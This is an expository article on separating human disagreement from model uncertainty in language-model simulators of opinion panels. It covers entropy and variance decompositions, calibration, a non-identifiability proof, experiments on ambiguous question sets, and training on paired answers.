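# Human disagreement and model uncertainty in simulated opinion panels

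## Two meanings of a predicted fifty-fifty split

A simulated opinion panel is a model, called the simulator, that predicts how a group of people would judge a question. The group is the panel, and each member who gives a verdict is a panelist. The panel is usually a sample that represents a larger population. The simulator is now most often a large language model, which reads the question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. People build simulators because real panels are slow and expensive. For example, a company that wants expert grades for a million chatbot answers cannot afford to buy them all. Many of the questions are about values and have no answer key, so the simulator can only predict what people think.

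A simulator may predict the next panelist's verdict, the opinion distribution (the share of the population that would give each answer), or the majority outcome (the side that wins). Some of these can be easier to predict than others. If a population leans 60 to 40 toward "yes", a large panel will almost certainly return a "yes" majority, but the next panelist's verdict remains hard to predict.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) compared two ways of getting an opinion distribution from a language model: reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer options in a single pass, and running it on the same question about a hundred times and counting the answers. The paper tested both methods on sentence pairs that had each been labelled by 50 or 100 people. The models matched the human shares poorly, especially where people disagreed most.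 Those models are long out of date, but the counting method is still used, and it is easy to mistake a hundred runs of one model for the answers of a hundred people. If 50 of the 100 runs return "yes", half of the population might say yes, or the model's training might contain nothing that bears on the question.

### Case A and case B

Suppose the question is whether a parent may secretly read a fourteen-year-old's messages, and the simulator outputs 50% "yes". Two very different states of information can produce that number.

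In case A, the simulator has good reason to expect an even split, perhaps because its training data include a large survey on nearly the same question. It assigns all of its probability to one opinion distribution, in which half of the population says yes.

In case B, the simulator assigns equal probability to two opinion distributions, one in which 90% of the population would say yes and one in which 10% would. Perhaps the answer depends on a local norm, and the training data don't show which answer that norm favors. The average of 90% and 10% is 50%, so the simulator again predicts a fifty-fifty split.

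The right forecast for the next panelist is 50% in both cases, but the cases differ for almost any other use of the number. A newspaper that printed "the public is evenly divided" would be correct in case A and certain to be wrong in case B. Polling ten real people would be almost a waste of money in case A, but in case B it would nearly settle what the public thinks.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by comparing a coin known to be fair with one whose bias is completely unknown. Averaging over the possible biases gives heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases, and the ignorance about the second coin is, in their words, "averaged out".

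Disagreement is the spread of answers within the population, and it remains however well the simulator knows the population. Model uncertainty is the simulator's lack of knowledge of the opinion distribution, and more data can reduce it. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty about one more panelist's answer, and it includes both. Machine-learning papers mostly call disagreement "aleatoric" (relating to chance) and model uncertainty "epistemic" (relating to knowledge). A second-order prediction, as in case B, gives probabilities to several possible opinion distributions instead of stating one.

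### The split in numbers

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a yes/no question where a share p says yes, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer. It is about 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split and reaches its maximum of one bit for an even split.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Disagreement is what one gets by working out the entropy of each opinion distribution that the simulator considers possible, and then averaging those entropies. Model uncertainty is the gap between the two:

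H(average of p) = average of H(p) + model uncertainty.

In case A there is only one possible distribution, so its entropy of 1 bit is all disagreement and model uncertainty is zero. In case B each of the two possible distributions has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so disagreement is 0.47 bits and model uncertainty is the remaining 0.53 of the 1 bit total.

The 0.53 bits of model uncertainty is how much one real answer would reveal, on average, about which opinion distribution is the true one (the technical name is mutual information). If the first panelist answers yes, the odds on the 90% population go from even to nine to one, and the forecast for the next panelist rises from 50% to 82%. Total uncertainty drops from 1 bit to 0.68. Disagreement is still 0.47, so model uncertainty has fallen to 0.21. In case A, the same answer would leave the forecast and both kinds of uncertainty unchanged.

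Variance splits in the same way. The variance of a yes/no answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and 0.09 at 90–10. The model uncertainty is the variance of p. In case B, both possible values of p lie 0.4 from the average, so this variance is 0.4² = 0.16.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible "yes" shares | 50% | 90% or 10%, equal odds |
| Disagreement, in bits | 1 | 0.47 |
| Model uncertainty, in bits | 0 | 0.53 |
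| Total, in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Disagreement, as variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Model uncertainty, as variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total, as variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains that the choice between the two measures depends on the decision at hand. It defines uncertainty as the expected penalty for the best available guess. If the task is to name a single number and the penalty is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the penalty is logarithmic (minus the log of the probability given to what happened), it is the entropy. Neither measure is truer, but they give different proportions. In case B, model uncertainty is 53% of the total by entropy and 64% by variance, so a claim that uncertainty is "mostly model uncertainty" needs to name the measure used.

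The entropy version gives a surprisingly low score to a simulator that seems completely ignorant. For a simulator that treats every "yes" share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calculates 0.19 nats of model uncertainty, or about 0.28 bits, roughly half of what case B has. Wimmer and colleagues had objected in 2023 that a uniform belief ought to score highest. Alamri and colleagues answer that the measure tracks how far the possible distributions lie from their average, and a uniform belief puts much of its weight near the middle. The low figure seems reasonable to me for panels, because many of those equally likely populations are divided, so a good part of the uncertainty would remain even if the true share were known.

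A more serious limitation is that the formula computes both human disagreement and model uncertainty from the simulator's own beliefs. If a simulator is certain of an even split but the real population is split 90–10, the formula still returns zero model uncertainty, so the overconfident simulator looks exactly like case A. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the averaged entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off.

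### Inconsistent panelists and small panels

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies survey researchers' standard model of this variation to the labelling of training data. In the model, an observed answer is a settled value plus an error specific to the occasion. Somebody who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next. The paper's labelling examples distinguish such errors from lasting differences between people. Two annotators may disagree on every trial about whether vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures, because only one of them has medical expertise. If an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on the next, the cause is probably fatigue.

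Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, puts both kinds of spread into one formula with model uncertainty, for answers on a numerical scale:

Var(y) = σ̄² + E[τ²] + Var(m).

Here y is a new answer from a randomly drawn panelist. The within-person noise σ̄² is the variance of one panelist's answers from occasion to occasion, averaged over panelists. The between-person spread τ² is the variance of panelists' settled views, and E[τ²] is its expected value given the data so far. The population's mean answer is m, and Var(m) is the model's uncertainty about that mean, which is the only term that shrinks as more answers come in.

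The same arithmetic works for yes/no answers and shows that case A has several versions. If the population consists of two fixed camps, the within-person noise is 0 and the between-person spread is 0.25. If nobody has a settled view and every answer is a coin toss, the two figures are reversed. If half of the panelists say yes four times in five and the other half one time in five, the noise is 0.16 and the spread is 0.09. Telling these populations apart requires asking the same people more than once, because a single answer from each person mixes both kinds of spread. Lail leaves the two merged because the method needs only their sum, which is enough for deciding where to buy more labels. For a question about values, however, merging them hides the difference between two entrenched camps and a public that has never thought about the matter. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under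 (Human) Label Variation* (2025), researchers usually treat all variation as noise or all of it as genuine.

A finite panel also adds sampling error. If a share p of the population would say yes, the share in a random panel of n people will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 people from an evenly split population, this is 5 percentage points, so results of 45% or 55% are common, and about one panel in twenty will fall outside the range from 40% to 60%. In case B, the result would be within about 3 points of either 90% or 10%, and almost never in between. The two cases therefore give the same forecast for one panelist but very different forecasts for a panel of 100.

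Real collections show sampling error of this size. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs, and for each pair 100 annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Lail split each set of 100 judgments in half, and the answer shares of the halves differed by 0.158, on a scale where 0 means identical and 2 means no overlap. A simulator whose answer shares differ from those of a 50-person panel by about that much may have nothing wrong with it. The majority answer can also change. Lee and colleagues report that the majority of ChaosNLI's new annotations differed from the earlier label on 22% of the items.

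Sampling error can affect both the data a simulator learns from and the data used to test it. If a simulator learned from small panels, their sampling error becomes part of its model uncertainty, and larger panels would reduce it. Even a perfect simulator will appear to make mistakes when tested against small panels, because their results also contain sampling error.

### Confidence or human variation?

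Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers on language systems were interpreting a model's probabilities in two ways. Some took a predicted 50% as the model's confidence that its answer was correct, while others took it as a forecast that human annotators would split evenly. What counts as a good probability differs between the two interpretations.

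On the confidence reading, one gathers all the predictions whose top answer received probability q and checks that a share q of them are correct:

Pr(top answer is correct | its probability is q) = q.

Of 100 predictions made at 0.9, then, 90 should be right. This is calibration, and it is an average over many questions. The human-variation reading sets a test for every question x separately, where f(k; x) is the model's probability for answer k:

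Pr(a person picks k | question x) = f(k; x).

Suppose a simulator in case B predicts 50% "yes" on each of a thousand questions, but half of the populations turn out to be at 90% "yes" and half at 10%. Across all the questions, the next panelist answers "yes" half of the time, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated. But every prediction fails the per-question test, because it is off by 40 points. In case A, where the populations really are evenly split, the same predictions pass both tests.

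Common explanations of calibration don't clearly distinguish the two meanings. Baan and colleagues quote one in which an event with a predicted probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. They observe that the "event" could be a person choosing a label or the model being right.

They argue that both kinds of information matter but that one distribution should not have to represent both, and there is a proof that it cannot. They would use the distribution for human variation and represent the model's own uncertainty separately, through a module that predicts errors, Bayesian methods that treat the model's parameters as uncertain, or a measure of how far a new input lies from the training data. They reason that ordinary training finds one best-fitting function from inputs to probabilities, and nothing in that function represents uncertainty about the function itself. However, reading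 the distribution as human variation is also problematic, because most datasets record a single annotation per item and so contain no variation to learn from.

They also match the confidence reading to epistemic uncertainty and the variation reading to aleatoric uncertainty. This match is not quite exact, because in case A the top answer is also right only half the time, although there is nothing left to learn. Where people disagree, calibrated confidence reflects total uncertainty, both epistemic and aleatoric.

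The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it leaves open how far real outputs mix human disagreement with model uncertainty. Later work suggests that they mix the two a good deal. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), on content moderation, found that models became less certain about a message as human annotators disagreed more about it, so the output contains some information about disagreement. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones and further from the human annotations. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that, in recent findings, language models used as annotators partially match human disagreement, to a degree that varies by model. A predicted 50% therefore reflects both disagreement and model uncertainty, in unknown proportions.

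### Does the boundary move?

An old objection to this distinction is that what counts as irreducible depends on what information one collects. Case A could include two rival parties, each supported by half of the population, with 90% of one party's supporters saying yes and 10% of the other's. A simulator given only the question faces 1 bit of disagreement. If it is also given each panelist's party, its forecasts become 90% or 10%, and 0.47 bits remain. The other 0.53 bits are now predictable from party.

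These are the same numbers as in case B, which gives the objection its force. Uncertainty that looked like a fixed property of the population disappeared with more information, just as model uncertainty does. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the general pattern with two overlapping classes that separate cleanly once the learner sees a second feature. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses the example of a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic detail. If this reasoning is carried far enough, "disagreement" just means whatever nobody asked the panelists about themselves.

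In practice, knowing a person's age and politics reduces this kind of uncertainty only so far. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a 2023 warning that variation between individuals does not reduce to group demographics. More detail can also make a particular case harder to predict. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property that seems to have almost no chance of selling until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which moves the chance closer to even. Extra information lowers this kind of uncertainty on average, but not necessarily for any one person.

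The principled reply is that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is well defined once the setting is specified. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, which is about engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the terms make unambiguous sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Sale and colleagues defended the distinction on similar grounds in 2026, according to Alamri and colleagues, who agree as long as one states what may change.

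For a panel, this means naming the population and the inputs. If the population is all adults in a country and the simulator sees only the text of the question, the share who would say yes is a fact, 50%, and learning everyone's party does not change it. Adding a party label changes the task, because the simulator must now predict the answer of a random supporter of one party, and those supporters are a different population with its own distribution of opinion. In case B, the missing fact is about the whole population, and knowing a panelist's party would not supply it. The reply seems stronger here than in much of machine learning, where the population is often unclear, because a panel normally has a defined one.

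Even with the population and the inputs settled, whether more data can reduce model uncertainty depends on which data is added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which all the training answers come from one place, where they are coin flips, while the prediction concerns another place, where a hidden fact decides the answers. If the noise in this construction is set at one in ten, the prediction is case B. Model uncertainty then stays at 0.53 bits however many training answers are added, because none of them gives any information about the hidden fact. But by Young's bound, ten answers to the question itself are enough to bring it below 0.01 bits on average.

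## Why one predicted distribution cannot show what a model does not know

Cases A and B specified the simulator's beliefs in full. A real language model usually gives only a single distribution over answers, from which a user has to infer whether 50% reflects a divided public or the model's lack of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) proved that no formula applied to that distribution can distinguish the two. They also tested the usual methods on questions with several right answers, and most did little better than guessing. Earlier tests had hidden the problem because nearly all of them used questions with one right answer.

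### Error as a distance from the truth

Tomov and colleagues define model uncertainty by comparing the prediction with the truth. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the predicted one, then

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the average logarithmic penalty for predicting p when the answers come from p*. H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, so it measures disagreement. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a sum over the possible answers k:

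KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(k) log [p*(k) / p(k)].

The divergence is zero if the prediction matches the truth and positive otherwise. If a model predicts an even yes/no split, the divergence is zero when the public is evenly split and 0.53 bits when the public is split 90–10 in either direction.

Those figures match the model uncertainty in cases A and B, but here they come from the true distribution p* instead of the simulator's beliefs, so only someone who already has p* can calculate them. The paper calls the divergence the true epistemic uncertainty, but "realized error" is a safer name because a model can be uncertain and still turn out to be right.

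### The proof

Take any prediction p over K possible answers, and consider two worlds in which a model might have made it.

1. In one world the true distribution is exactly p. The realized error is zero.
2. In the other, everybody gives the answer that the model rated least likely. If that answer had probability p_min, the realized error is −log p_min. The K probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K, and the error is at least log K.
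3. The prediction is the same in both worlds, so any score calculated from it is the same too. The score therefore cannot show whether the error is zero or at least log K.

For a yes/no question, log K is one bit. A 50/50 prediction has exactly that error when the public is unanimous. The error can be larger for a prediction of 80% "yes": if everyone says no, it is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

The result applies to entropy, the probability of the top answer, the gap between the top two answers, and any function trained on the predicted probabilities. Running the model a hundred times on the same question doesn't avoid the problem, because the runs only give a better estimate of p.

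The proof shows that the bad world is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Entropy might still correlate with error quite well on a particular set of questions. The proof also doesn't cover anything that is not a function of p, such as the wording of the question or the activity inside the network.

Outside knowledge about the truth can also make the calculation possible. If we knew that the public was evenly split on every question in a set, we could calculate the error directly from the prediction, and a confident prediction would certainly be a bad one. Tomov and colleagues explain in an appendix that the difficulty comes from not knowing in advance how much people disagree, rather than from the disagreement itself.

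### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

We have that kind of outside knowledge for trivia questions. If everyone who knows the answer would give the same one, H(p*) is zero and the realized error is −log of the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

When only one answer is right, high entropy guarantees some error. If a prediction over two answers has an entropy of at least 0.72 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 80%. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 80%, and the error is at least 0.32 bits.

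Low entropy does not guarantee low error, because a model can be confident and wrong. If the entropy is at most 0.47 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 90%. The error is then at most 0.15 bits if that answer is right and at least 3.3 bits if it is wrong, so a model with a low average error cannot make many such mistakes. For example, if the average error is 0.2 bits and the model is this confident on 80% of the questions, the paper's bound implies that at most about 7.5% of the confident predictions are wrong. Entropy and error must therefore rise and fall together, at least for a reasonably good model.

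Both arguments fail when people disagree. A spread-out prediction may match a divided public perfectly, while a confident one may be bad. For example, predicting 95% "yes" for an evenly split public gives an error of 1.2 bits. Good average performance is no longer a reason to trust a confident prediction, because a good model of a divided public would not be confident.

### Counting answers in Wikipedia

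Testing this requires questions whose true answer distributions are known. Tomov and colleagues started from MAQA and AmbigQA, two collections of questions with several valid answers. They had a language model reword each question to request a single answer, such as one component of the fire triangle. Then they searched about 65 million short passages from English Wikipedia for those containing both a keyword from the question and one of the valid answers. Another language model checked whether each passage stated the fact, because a passage can mention Steve Jobs and Apple without saying that he founded it.

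The relative counts served as the true distribution. For the fire triangle, the search found heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, it found Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, or 67% and 33%. Dropping every question with an answer the search never found left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The MAQA questions are more divided, with an average entropy of 1.6 bits against 0.9 for AmbigQA. The comparison set was TriviaQA, a standard set of questions with one answer each.

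They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. To estimate p, they drew 30 answers per question and grouped those with the same meaning. They compared three families of methods:

- Output-based measures use the model's answers. The best known is semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after grouping by meaning. Another, iterative prompting, puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how far the model's own answers shift. Its inventors designed it for questions with several answers.
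- Probes are small models that try to predict the realized error from the network's internal activations, just before it starts to answer.
- The ensemble treats the three language models as three possible views of the world and calculates the mutual information from the entropy split, which is high when the models contradict each other.

The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher realized error. Random guessing would score 0.5.

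| | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Several (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based measures | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Across all methods, scores range from 0.65 to 0.91 on the single-answer questions, from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA. Scores are somewhat better on AmbigQA than on MAQA, probably partly because many AmbigQA questions have one dominant answer and so are almost like trivia questions.

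The scores also fall steadily as the true answers become more divided. On the most divided questions, several methods drop below 0.5, so higher entropy goes with *lower* error. This fits the theory, since only a spread-out prediction can match spread-out answers. High entropy therefore indicates higher error on some questions and lower error on others, and users cannot tell which without knowing how divided people are.

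The problem was worse in larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion version of Gemma 3, the score of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often hasn't learned any of the answers and produces various arbitrary ones, so its high entropy does indicate ignorance, while the entropy of a larger model increasingly reflects the valid answers because it has learned more of them.

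The conclusion about probes is less certain, because the proof does not apply to them and they were trained on at most a few hundred MAQA questions, which is few for activations with thousands of dimensions. However, the probes did no better on AmbigQA, which has over five times as many questions. When they only had to sort large errors from small ones, they scored 0.64 to 0.71 on the ambiguous sets, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. So the activations seem to contain some information about the error, though these probes recovered little of it.

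In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found much the same when the target was instead whether the model's answer matched any accepted answer. Uncertainty scores tracked mistakes closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, iterative prompting scored 0.01 on AmbigQA with Qwen3-14B.

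To supply the missing information, Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on labels that mark which questions are ambiguous, and gave its output to the program that predicts mistakes. With semantic entropy as the uncertainty measure, the AmbigQA score rose from 0.42 to 0.51. The true ambiguity labels helped less than the classifier's guesses (0.47). Staliūnaitė and colleagues think a graded probability is more useful than a yes/no label. They tuned their models on the same questions they report results on, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones.

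### Can an ensemble be uncertain and right?

Tomov and colleagues' separate argument against ensembles is that high disagreement among the models doesn't imply a high error. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is at its maximum, and their average gives each answer a probability of one third. If the true distribution also gives each answer one third, the realized error is zero.

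A Bayesian would not accept this as a failure. On the Bayesian view, model uncertainty is the error one should *expect* given what one knows, and a lucky outcome doesn't show that the expectation was wrong. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the identity behind this view. Let p_θ be the distribution that would be true if the model with parameters θ were correct, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions, weighted by how plausible each θ is. Then

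mutual information = average over θ of KL(p_θ ‖ p̄).

Suppose a simulator assigns equal probability to three possible populations, with "yes" shares of 90%, 50% and 10%. It predicts 50%. Its error will be 0.53 bits if the true share is 90% or 10% and zero if it is 50%, so the expected error is 0.35 bits. If the public turns out to be evenly split, the prediction was accurate, but the simulator's uncertainty beforehand was still justified.

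Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, go further and argue that "there is nothing like a 'ground truth' epistemic uncertainty", because such uncertainty is not a property of the data. If they are right, a prediction's divergence from the truth cannot be the true model uncertainty.

The reply answers the ensemble argument, but it does not explain the experimental scores. Expected errors should match actual errors on average, because luck should even out over hundreds of questions. Suppose half of the questions are like case A, and on the other half the simulator considers the three populations possible and assigns them the correct probabilities. If we compare one question from each half, the uncertain one has the larger error two times in three, and otherwise both errors are zero. Counting ties as half gives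 a score of 0.83. The ensemble scored 0.50 to 0.51 on MAQA, so the disagreement among these three models did not measure expected error.

The choice of models is the likely cause. The identity holds for a learner that weights its possible models by their real plausibility, and Paplhám and colleagues note that it is no longer exact if the truth lies outside those models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are only three models trained on overlapping text. They can easily share a mistake, and their differences may have little to do with what is known about the question. The experiment is therefore evidence against using a handful of available models as a substitute for Bayesian beliefs, but it doesn't show whether a better second-order prediction would do well.

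Comparing different models can still work as a substitute when there is one right answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the other models disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. Cross-model disagreement was most informative on tasks with a unique correct answer, such as factual questions and translation.

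The Bayesian reply also doesn't refute the main proof, because a Bayesian who sees only the 50% can't tell case A from case B either.

### Word counts are not opinions

These experiments differ most from an opinion panel in where the true distribution comes from. Theirs is a count of how often a fact appears in text. Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of people would name Elsa if asked for a princess in *Frozen*. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the MAQA distributions alongside two datasets whose true distributions come from disagreement among human annotators, and describes the MAQA kind as "factual uncertainty". The gap between text counts and people's answers would probably be wider on questions about values, since the people who write about a controversy are not a random sample of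 the public.

Tomov and colleagues defend the counts by arguing that an ideal model with unlimited training data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this limit. They repeated the analysis with counts from two other large text collections and got similar scores. Allowing for error in the counts made the methods look worse. In the most cautious version, semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3 12B on AmbigQA fell from 0.66 to 0.56. These checks make it unlikely that inaccurate counts explain the result, but they all still use text frequency as the truth.

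The estimate of p also has weaknesses. If a valid answer never appears among the 30 samples, the calculation gives it a probability of 1%. An answer with a true share of one-third then adds about 1.7 bits to the error. Much of the measured error may therefore come from answers the model left out, which would rarely happen on a yes/no question. The printed formula also weights each sampled answer by its probability, even though likely answers already appear more often in the sample. Unless the code removes duplicates, an 80–20 prediction would come out as 94–6.

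The models were small, open and already behind the frontier in 2025. The trend within the Gemma family suggests that size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but it covers only one family, up to 27 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned versions, entropy also fell to zero on most of the ambiguous questions. A model with zero entropy always gives the same answer, however spread out the true distribution is, so its output can't be used to estimate either kind of uncertainty. These limits don't affect the proof, which assumes nothing about where the true distribution comes from or how large the model is.

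### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Image classifiers' estimates of disagreement can be tested against real human disagreement, because several datasets include labels from many people for the same picture. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods on the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods make second-order predictions, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into estimates of disagreement and of model uncertainty.

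The two estimates put the images in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, their rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. If the split worked, some images should have scored high on one estimate and low on the other.

Some correlation is to be expected, because ambiguous images were also rarer in the ImageNet training data, and a model learns less about rare kinds of images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separately built estimators, one of which measures how unusual an image is. They concluded that the formulas were at fault, not the images. But the low correlation does not by itself show that each estimator measures its own kind of uncertainty, because one of them could be measuring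 something else entirely.

Paplhám and colleagues later questioned using the correlation as a test at all. With about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, they calculated the true disagreement and the realized error directly and found a correlation of 0.87 between them. Classifiers make most of their errors on pictures that people also find hard. The high correlations on CIFAR-10 may therefore be accurate. This objection weakens the ImageNet result less, since even the lowest correlation there is well above 0.45, although rough human labels could have made the 0.45 ceiling look lower than it is.

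A proper test needs images on which the error and the total penalty differ clearly, and Paplhám and colleagues found only two such datasets among those they studied, one of pigs and one of trees. They tested how well each method chose which images to refuse when the aim was to limit both the total penalty and the part that better knowledge would have avoided. With perfect estimates of the two uncertainties, a weighted sum of them would give the best possible choice. For the typical method, using both estimates instead of the better one alone brought the choice only 4% closer to that ideal on one dataset and 9% closer on the other.

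## Training on two or more answers to each question

No formula can calculate model uncertainty from a single predicted distribution, and an ensemble of ready-made language models estimated it badly. Another approach is to collect answers from two people for each training question. A simulator can then learn to predict how often the two people agree, which provides the information needed to estimate model uncertainty.

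### Two doctors and one X-ray

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain the idea with X-ray scans. A model predicts the probability that a doctor would say a bone needs a cast, and it predicts 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan might be ambiguous, so that doctors split evenly on each one. Or half of the scans might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, but the model fails to distinguish them.

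Suppose each scan appears only once, with a label from one doctor, and half of the labels are "cast". Doctors might be evenly split on every scan, or they might all agree that half of the scans need a cast and the other half don't. Both cases would produce the same even mix of labels, even with another million scans, so no training method could determine which is true.

Now suppose a second doctor labels each scan without knowing the first doctor's label. The two doctors will disagree on half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous, and on none if they are clear.

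If the clear fractures share a visible feature, a better network may still learn it from single labels, and its predictions for those scans will move away from 50%. But we cannot tell from these labels whether the scans that remain at 50% share another feature that the network has missed.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to a theorem that Barber published in 2020. Suppose each question appears once, with one answer, and a method guarantees an interval for the true "yes" share without assuming anything about the population. Barber proved that most of its intervals must include 0% or 100%, roughly because single answers can never rule out that the population is unanimous on every question. A narrow guaranteed interval around 50% is therefore impossible with one answer per question. Johnson and colleagues show that two answers per question remove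 this obstacle.

### Counting split pairs

People are rarely unanimous about values, but we can still tell case A from case B by the same reasoning. In case A, each panelist says yes with probability one half, so two panelists give different answers 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. In case B, either 90% or 10% of the population says yes, and in both situations two panelists give different answers 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

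| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 25% | 41% |
| They split | 50% | 18% |
| Both say no | 25% | 41% |
| Second says yes, if the first did | 50% | 82% |

The last row gives the model uncertainty directly. If p is the predicted chance of a "yes", then

model uncertainty = p × (p after one "yes" − p).

In case A this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In case B it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance of the possible "yes" shares.

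The formula works because p × (p after one "yes") is the probability that both panelists say yes. If a share s of the population says yes, that probability is s². Averaging s² over the possible populations and subtracting the square of the average share gives the variance of s. The pairs also give the disagreement, which is half the split rate, or 0.25 in case A and 0.09 in case B.

One pair of answers provides very little evidence, since two panelists could easily agree in either case. Pairs from many questions that receive the same prediction can distinguish the cases without a large panel on any single question. Over 100 such questions, about 50 pairs would split in case A and about 18 in case B, and chance would rarely move either count by more than ten.

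### Predicting the second answer from the first

Johnson and colleagues developed a training method in which each example contains a question and two people's answers. The network learns to predict one answer from the question alone, and then the other from the question and the first answer. For a language model, this only requires putting both answers after the question in the training text.

The paper's title comes from an analogy with a student who peeks at a neighbor's exam, which helps only if the student doesn't know the answer. Similarly, one person's answer should improve the network's prediction of another's only if the network has not already learned the opinion distribution. Johnson and colleagues call this use of the first answer "cheating" and measure how much the network does it.

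Once the network is trained, the user can make the measurement without real panelists. The user picks a possible answer and reads its probability, then inserts that answer as if somebody had given it and reads the probability that a second person would give it too. For a well-trained simulator in case B, the two readings would be 50% and 82%.

The method aims at a property called second-order calibration. The simulator outputs a mean prediction m and a variance v for each question. Take all the questions that receive the same m and v, and let s be the true "yes" share on each of them. In the compact version that Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) give in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, the simulator is second-order calibrated if

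average of s = m, and

average of s² = m² + v.

The first equation is ordinary calibration. The second holds when v equals the variance of the true shares around the prediction. The simulator in case B that predicted 50% on a thousand questions satisfies the first equation whatever v it reports, but it satisfies the second only if it reports 0.16.

Johnson and colleagues proved that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers. If "both yes" happens 41% of the time when the simulator predicts 41%, and likewise for the other combinations, then the mean and variance calculated from those predictions are second-order calibrated. The conversion also works in reverse, so a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 imply a 0.5² + 0.16 = 41% chance that both answers are yes.

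This matters in practice because developers already know how to train for ordinary calibration. The usual logarithmic penalty, applied to pairs of answers, rewards calibrated probabilities for those pairs, and the variance can be calculated from them. With an ensemble, disagreement among the members is not guaranteed to reflect their error. In a small demonstration by Johnson and colleagues, the true probability varied too quickly for the networks to fit. All the members of the ensemble smoothed over the variation in the same way, so their predictions agreed and indicated almost no uncertainty where they were wrong.

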